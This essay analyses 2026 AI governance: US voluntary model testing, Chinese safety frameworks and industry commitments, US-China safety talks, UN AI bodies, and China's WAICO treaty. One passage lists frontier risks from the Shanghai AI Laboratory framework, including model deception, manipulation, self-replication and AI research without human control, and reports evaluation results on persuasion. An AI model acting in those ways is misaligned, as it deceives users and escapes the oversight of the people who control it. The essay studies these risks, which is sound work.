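The order also states that its section on testing does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. So the United States now has a capability threshold, which the Action Plan lacks, but it applies only to cyber risks and companies can ignore it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so in practice it was willing to use compulsion against a developer.

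Outsiders know little about how the tests work. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

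The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA both helps to set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, should check the assessments.

CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried in November by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had announced a new director as recently as May. Officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' version of the report, *AP sources* (2026). That version calls CAISI "CAISSI", apparently a new name that includes "Super Intelligence".

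American testers thus have better access to models than the Action Plan would provide. But a regulator in Brazil could hardly accept the result of a classified test that an intelligence agency runs against a threshold the regulator is not allowed to see.

### Chinese frameworks and company promises

The Action Plan did not specify the tiers or risks, but Chinese standards experts later defined some of them. TC260 had issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024 to carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the framework's introduction. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the Action Plan. It classifies risks more finely and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

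Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The Action Plan barely addresses the abuse of open-source models, an awkward subject for a government that promotes open models abroad. The framework guides the people who write standards and is not a law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's internet regulator uses updates to the framework to keep its influence over AI policy. Yao still cited version 2.0 in July 2026.

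Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which CAICT and an industry alliance released in December 2024 and updated at WAIC 2025. Five more companies had signed by then, including Honor and ZTE, bringing the total to 22. The signatories promise to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about their models. The update adds promises to take part in international discussions and do more to assess misuse in high-risk settings, but it drops an earlier mention of AI agents and robots. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the examples too generic to show what any one company does.

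The most detailed Chinese work came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a major research institute, which wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. It is a guideline for developers and, unlike point 10, it names severe risks and sets a warning line and a red line for them. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception by the model, self-replication, and AI that does AI research without human control.

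The laboratory tested 18 leading models against these lines and published the results in July 2025. None crossed a red line. Most crossed the warning line for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. No model crossed even the warning line for cyberattacks. These results were soon out of date. Eleven months later, American officials were so worried about one model's cyber abilities that they made Anthropic suspend it.

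The obvious Chinese partner for a foreign government on testing would be the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. A planning official said at WAIC 2025 that it had been set up "with the support of the government", the first public confirmation of government backing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees CnAISDA as a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty.

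### Promising signals, or safety in parallel?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, is optimistic about Beijing's intentions. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including the Action Plan's call for a recognized safety framework. The strongest comes from Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC in July 2026, when he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Action Plan, issued a year earlier, mentions only "controllability" and does not name loss of control as a risk.

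The memo is good evidence that Chinese leaders know about the danger and are willing to talk about it, but weaker evidence of what they would accept. MIRI compiled statements that show willingness, so the list contains few signs of reluctance. Several of the starkest warnings come from scientists such as Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, who do not decide policy. None of the quotations commits China to stop training a model or to admit foreign inspectors.

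Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present and proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would reduce risks at home out of self-interest, and officials and scientists would exchange information on threats and how to test for them. Some of this information could help a rival build better AI, but Sheehan would accept that if the gain in safety were much larger, as with a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

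Chinese or American officials could describe tests they never run, but Sheehan replies that the talks do not depend on trust. Specialists can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, although this does not guarantee that it will act. That seems right, but the approach does little about a risk that a government understands and takes anyway for fear of losing the race. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough.

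Sheehan's reading fits the Action Plan better than the other one, because governments could carry out nearly everything in point 10 separately and then share what they learn. It also fits what the US and Chinese governments have done since their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed on new AI safety talks. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks would let Washington learn about China's advances and weak points.

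US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September, and chip export controls were kept off the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Sheehan had argued for separating the two issues so that neither side would treat safety as leverage. However, China's commerce ministry described the two countries' first AI dialogue, held that month, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

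Trump and Xi agreed on the alert channel in Washington later in September. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be close to both Sheehan's proposal and the last sentence of point 10, though the drafters had wanted platforms open to all countries rather than a private bilateral channel.

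Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported a deal on minimum guardrails, which would be more significant but needs confirmation from a stronger source. On the same day, Trump spoke out against global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

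It is unclear whether the new dialogue has held a meeting of its own. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

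## The United Nations as the main channel, and the new organization in Shanghai

Safety talks between Washington and Beijing leave out every other country. The Action Plan instead proposes, in point 11, to "take the U.N. as the main channel" for making rules and to build a "multilateral global digital governance system" that respects national sovereignty. A year later, China founded its own AI organization outside the UN.

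### What point 11 asks for

Calling the UN the "main" channel leaves room for the standards bodies in point 8, bilateral talks and new organizations. It also ranks the UN above smaller groups such as the G7, to which China does not belong. Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and most of them are developing countries.

Sovereignty is a state's right to govern its own territory without outside interference. For AI, this means first that each government writes its own rules, including on what a chatbot may tell people about politics. The Chinese government has since stretched the idea so that it also requires some governments to help others develop AI. In October 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty" and said that all countries should gain the basic capability to develop AI on their own,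 China News Service reported.

A small country may well want both kinds of sovereignty. But the first also protects a government that uses AI to watch its critics, and point 11 does not limit it. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not contain the phrase "human rights".

### A seat at the table, but no vote

In multilateral rule-making, governments negotiate and decide, while in multistakeholder rule-making, companies, researchers and civil society help make the decision. The Internet Engineering Task Force is multistakeholder. Anyone can join the working groups that write the internet's technical standards, and governments have no special vote. In multilateral negotiations, governments can ignore the people a rule affects. Companies that can pay staff to attend every meeting can dominate an open multistakeholder forum.

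The Action Plan calls for a multilateral system in point 11, and the heading of point 13 promises an "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model". Under point 13, AI companies are to "engage in dialogue and exchanges" and learn from each other, and think tanks are to create platforms where researchers, developers and officials "maintain communication on technology and policy". But none of them gets a vote, a right to propose rules or a right to be heard before governments decide.

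The Action Plan goes slightly further in supporting governance platforms with "the joint participation of relevant entities", but it does not say which entities are relevant or what participation includes. In Point 1, it invites "social organizations" and "individual citizens" to help spread AI, but it mentions neither in Point 13.

Who decides matters because governments and other groups have different priorities for AI governance. Before the first UN meeting on the subject, organizers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The participants chose whether to write in, so they are not a representative sample of world opinion, but their responses suggest that a system run by governments alone would put capacity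 building ahead of safety. That would suit China, whose offer to developing countries is mostly capacity building.

### The UN panel and the UN Dialogue

Point 11 backs two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set them up a month after the plan came out, in resolution A/RES/79/325. China can take only part of the credit, since UN members had already committed to both in the Global Digital Compact.

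The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. In July 2026 they presented the panel's first report, which covers topics from economics to child safety. The report says that governments need evidence to regulate AI, but warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

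The co-chairs nevertheless declined to recommend any policies, arguing that doing so would politicize the panel's evidence-gathering. They also had little choice, because under the resolution, the report is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like those of the UN's climate panel. Leaving out recommendations helps because scientists from rival countries can agree on findings more easily than on advice. But governments then have to work out for themselves what to do about a problem that the panel considers urgent.

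An annual report is also slow for this subject. The panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows three to eight times between annual reports. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs between reports, including one on how well different governance instruments work.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, and repeated a call for controls on autonomous weapons. These proposals are not binding, because the Dialogue is a place for discussion.

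Experts who met on 23 July to assess the summer's summits were divided about the Dialogue. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. They also noticed that the panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

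The Dialogue, the UN's general forum on AI, has only one more meeting scheduled. If China wants the UN to remain the main channel, it will have to help persuade the other members to extend the Dialogue.

### A treaty in Shanghai

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in his July 2025 speech. Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. In June 2026 Chinese officials were still stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

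Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding treaty of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports 29 signatories and describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective.

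The 29 first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Some experts at the July meeting correctly remarked that WAICO had no Western members, but they also said it had few African ones, when African countries made up about a third of the signatories. At least eight more governments signed at the end of July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, and the state broadcaster CCTV adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

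The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the treaty on 6 November in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Three days later Guo confirmed the ratification and said there were 38 founding members, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*.

These "founding members" have signed, but signing does not normally make a state a party to a treaty that requires ratification. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains that under Article 15 the treaty enters into force after three ratifications (2026). Guo said that China was "taking the lead to ratify", which suggests that few others, if any, had done so. By early December there was no sign that the treaty was in force. Xi had announced in July that WAICO had come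 into being, but in November Guo was still talking about getting it "up and running".

The low threshold matters because of how WAICO will take decisions. Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of the members must be present at a plenary session of its Council. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Rounding up at each step gives these minimums, provided that nobody abstains:

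| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras puts the minimum number of votes needed to adopt a decision at 13 for 29 members, which is slightly too low if fractions are rounded up. The rule is ordinary, since the UN General Assembly also decides important questions by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a lower quorum. But with only three members, China and one partner could adopt a decision without the third. Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to settle many practical arrangements, so the first countries to ratify may write those rules for the rest.

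The Chinese government's summaries of the treaty mention no budget and no power to inspect companies, set binding standards or penalize members. WAICO may mainly organize training and projects, which would fit Guo's statement that it is to "focus on the practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South".

### Does WAICO compete with the UN?

China presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN. WAICO's founding treaty follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. The UN panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue lets governments talk, so WAICO could sensibly take on work that neither does, such as building laboratories and training engineers. China has also worked on capacity building through the General Assembly, which adopted China's resolution on the subject by consensus in 2024.

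The division of labour is a stronger argument than the symbols. Many organizations outside the UN appeal to its Charter. NATO's founding treaty, for example, opens by reaffirming faith in the Charter's purposes and principles, but NATO is not part of the UN. Guterres attended the ceremony but signed nothing, and Secretaries-General attend many such events. A formal link would require an agreement like those between the UN and its specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization. The Chinese summaries mention no such agreement and call WAICO "independent".

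Those who see a rival can point to the treaty's aims, which include cooperation and "global governance", the Dialogue's own subject. Tanner and colleagues write that China has ambitions to build "an alternative institutional structure". Xi has also described WAICO in grand terms. Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), published in Botswana, quotes him calling it "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and an answer to the call of the Global South.

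For now WAICO can hardly compete with other institutions. Some experts at the July meeting dismissed it as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and thought China had done more to build other countries' capabilities by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Conflict could arise if WAICO began to issue its own rules or safety standards, especially if the Dialogue lapsed after May 2027. A permanent secretariat in Shanghai would then be the obvious place to continue the discussion, under a treaty that no Western government has signed.

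### Washington's position

The White House was suspicious of international bodies. The US plan has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", which lists the UN, the G7, the G20 and the ITU among those that have proposed AI rules or strategies. It says too many of these efforts favour "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. As with technical standards, the plan calls for American diplomats to argue for a lighter approach from inside these bodies.

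Two months later, the United States took a harsher tone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. But the day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that Washington would lead work on an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The administration was willing to use the UN for a particular task, but not to accept general rules from it.

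The objection to general rules has some merit. In a body where each state has one vote, governments that censor their own citizens would help decide what counts as safe or responsible AI. Negotiations among 193 states are also slow, and could produce a text that is out of date by the time they adopt it. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue has central control over AI. Kratsios's argument applies to a possible future organization, which the United States could oppose while participating fully in the panel and the Dialogue.

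At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, the United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Working-level participation fits poorly with the US plan, because countering Chinese influence from inside a body requires senior people and allies to be present. By contrast, Xi himself spoke in Shanghai ten days after the Geneva meeting closed.

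The administration put more effort into its own supply-chain group, Pax Silica, whose members sign a declaration that is not legally binding. Ten members joined at the second summit in Washington in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and the European Union. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI, six more than the first group that signed the WAICO treaty.

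Experts at the July meeting doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer yet. It had published no framework or roadmap, and its first money came from an existing fund under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. Participants also said that many of its members mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models after the June export order.

### Kazakhstan joins both

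Several of the experts worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Kazakhstan is evidence against the two-bloc view. It joined Pax Silica at the June summit, and three weeks later its deputy prime minister and AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai. It also has a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of national leaders, company executives and UN officials that the ITU helped launch that same month.

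Kazakhstan has good reason to belong to both groups, since membership gives it two sources of projects and investment. It borders China and Russia and has minerals that American officials want in their supply chains. Neither China nor the United States made it leave the other's group.

The case shows that a country did not have to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO in the summer of 2026, when joining both committed it to almost nothing. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and WAICO's treaty was not yet in force. Stricter commitments would put pressure on countries to choose. Washington might supply advanced chips only to data centres that keep out Chinese equipment, or WAICO might adopt a safety standard that American companies refused to meet. A country that bought from both sides would then have to choose for that data centre or product, even if it kept both memberships.

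### State control, or an empty chair?

Critics at the Atlantic Council draw different lessons for Washington from China's push to govern AI through the UN. Graham Brookie and Konstantinos Komaitis see the Action Plan as an attempt to put the rules for AI under state control. Their colleague Trisha Ray argues mainly that Washington made a mistake by giving up its power to set the agenda.

The wording of points 11 and 13 supports Brookie and Komaitis, because it has states build the system and limits everyone else to discussion. The Shanghai treaty follows the same pattern. Member states sit on a Council, and the published summaries mention no decision-making role for companies or civil society. But the UN bodies that China endorsed are more open. The Dialogue held a plenary for non-governmental groups, and independent scientists write the panel's reports. China accepted these arrangements,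 perhaps because neither body can bind it.

Ray's point holds for the UN but less well elsewhere. The Americans who went to Geneva were too junior to lead, and China was free to speak for developing countries that wanted help with skills and infrastructure. Washington still set the agenda at its own summit, where it got 34 governments to support a joint statement. The influence it gave up was mostly over countries outside that group.

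The two criticisms are connected. If Brookie and Komaitis are right about what Beijing wants, Washington has more to lose by staying at working level, because companies and civil society groups have no vote at the UN and depend on sympathetic governments to defend their place there. The European Union can provide some of that support. Its representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, argued for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But the experts who met in July agreed that any multilateral forum would be more likely to succeed if the United States took part.
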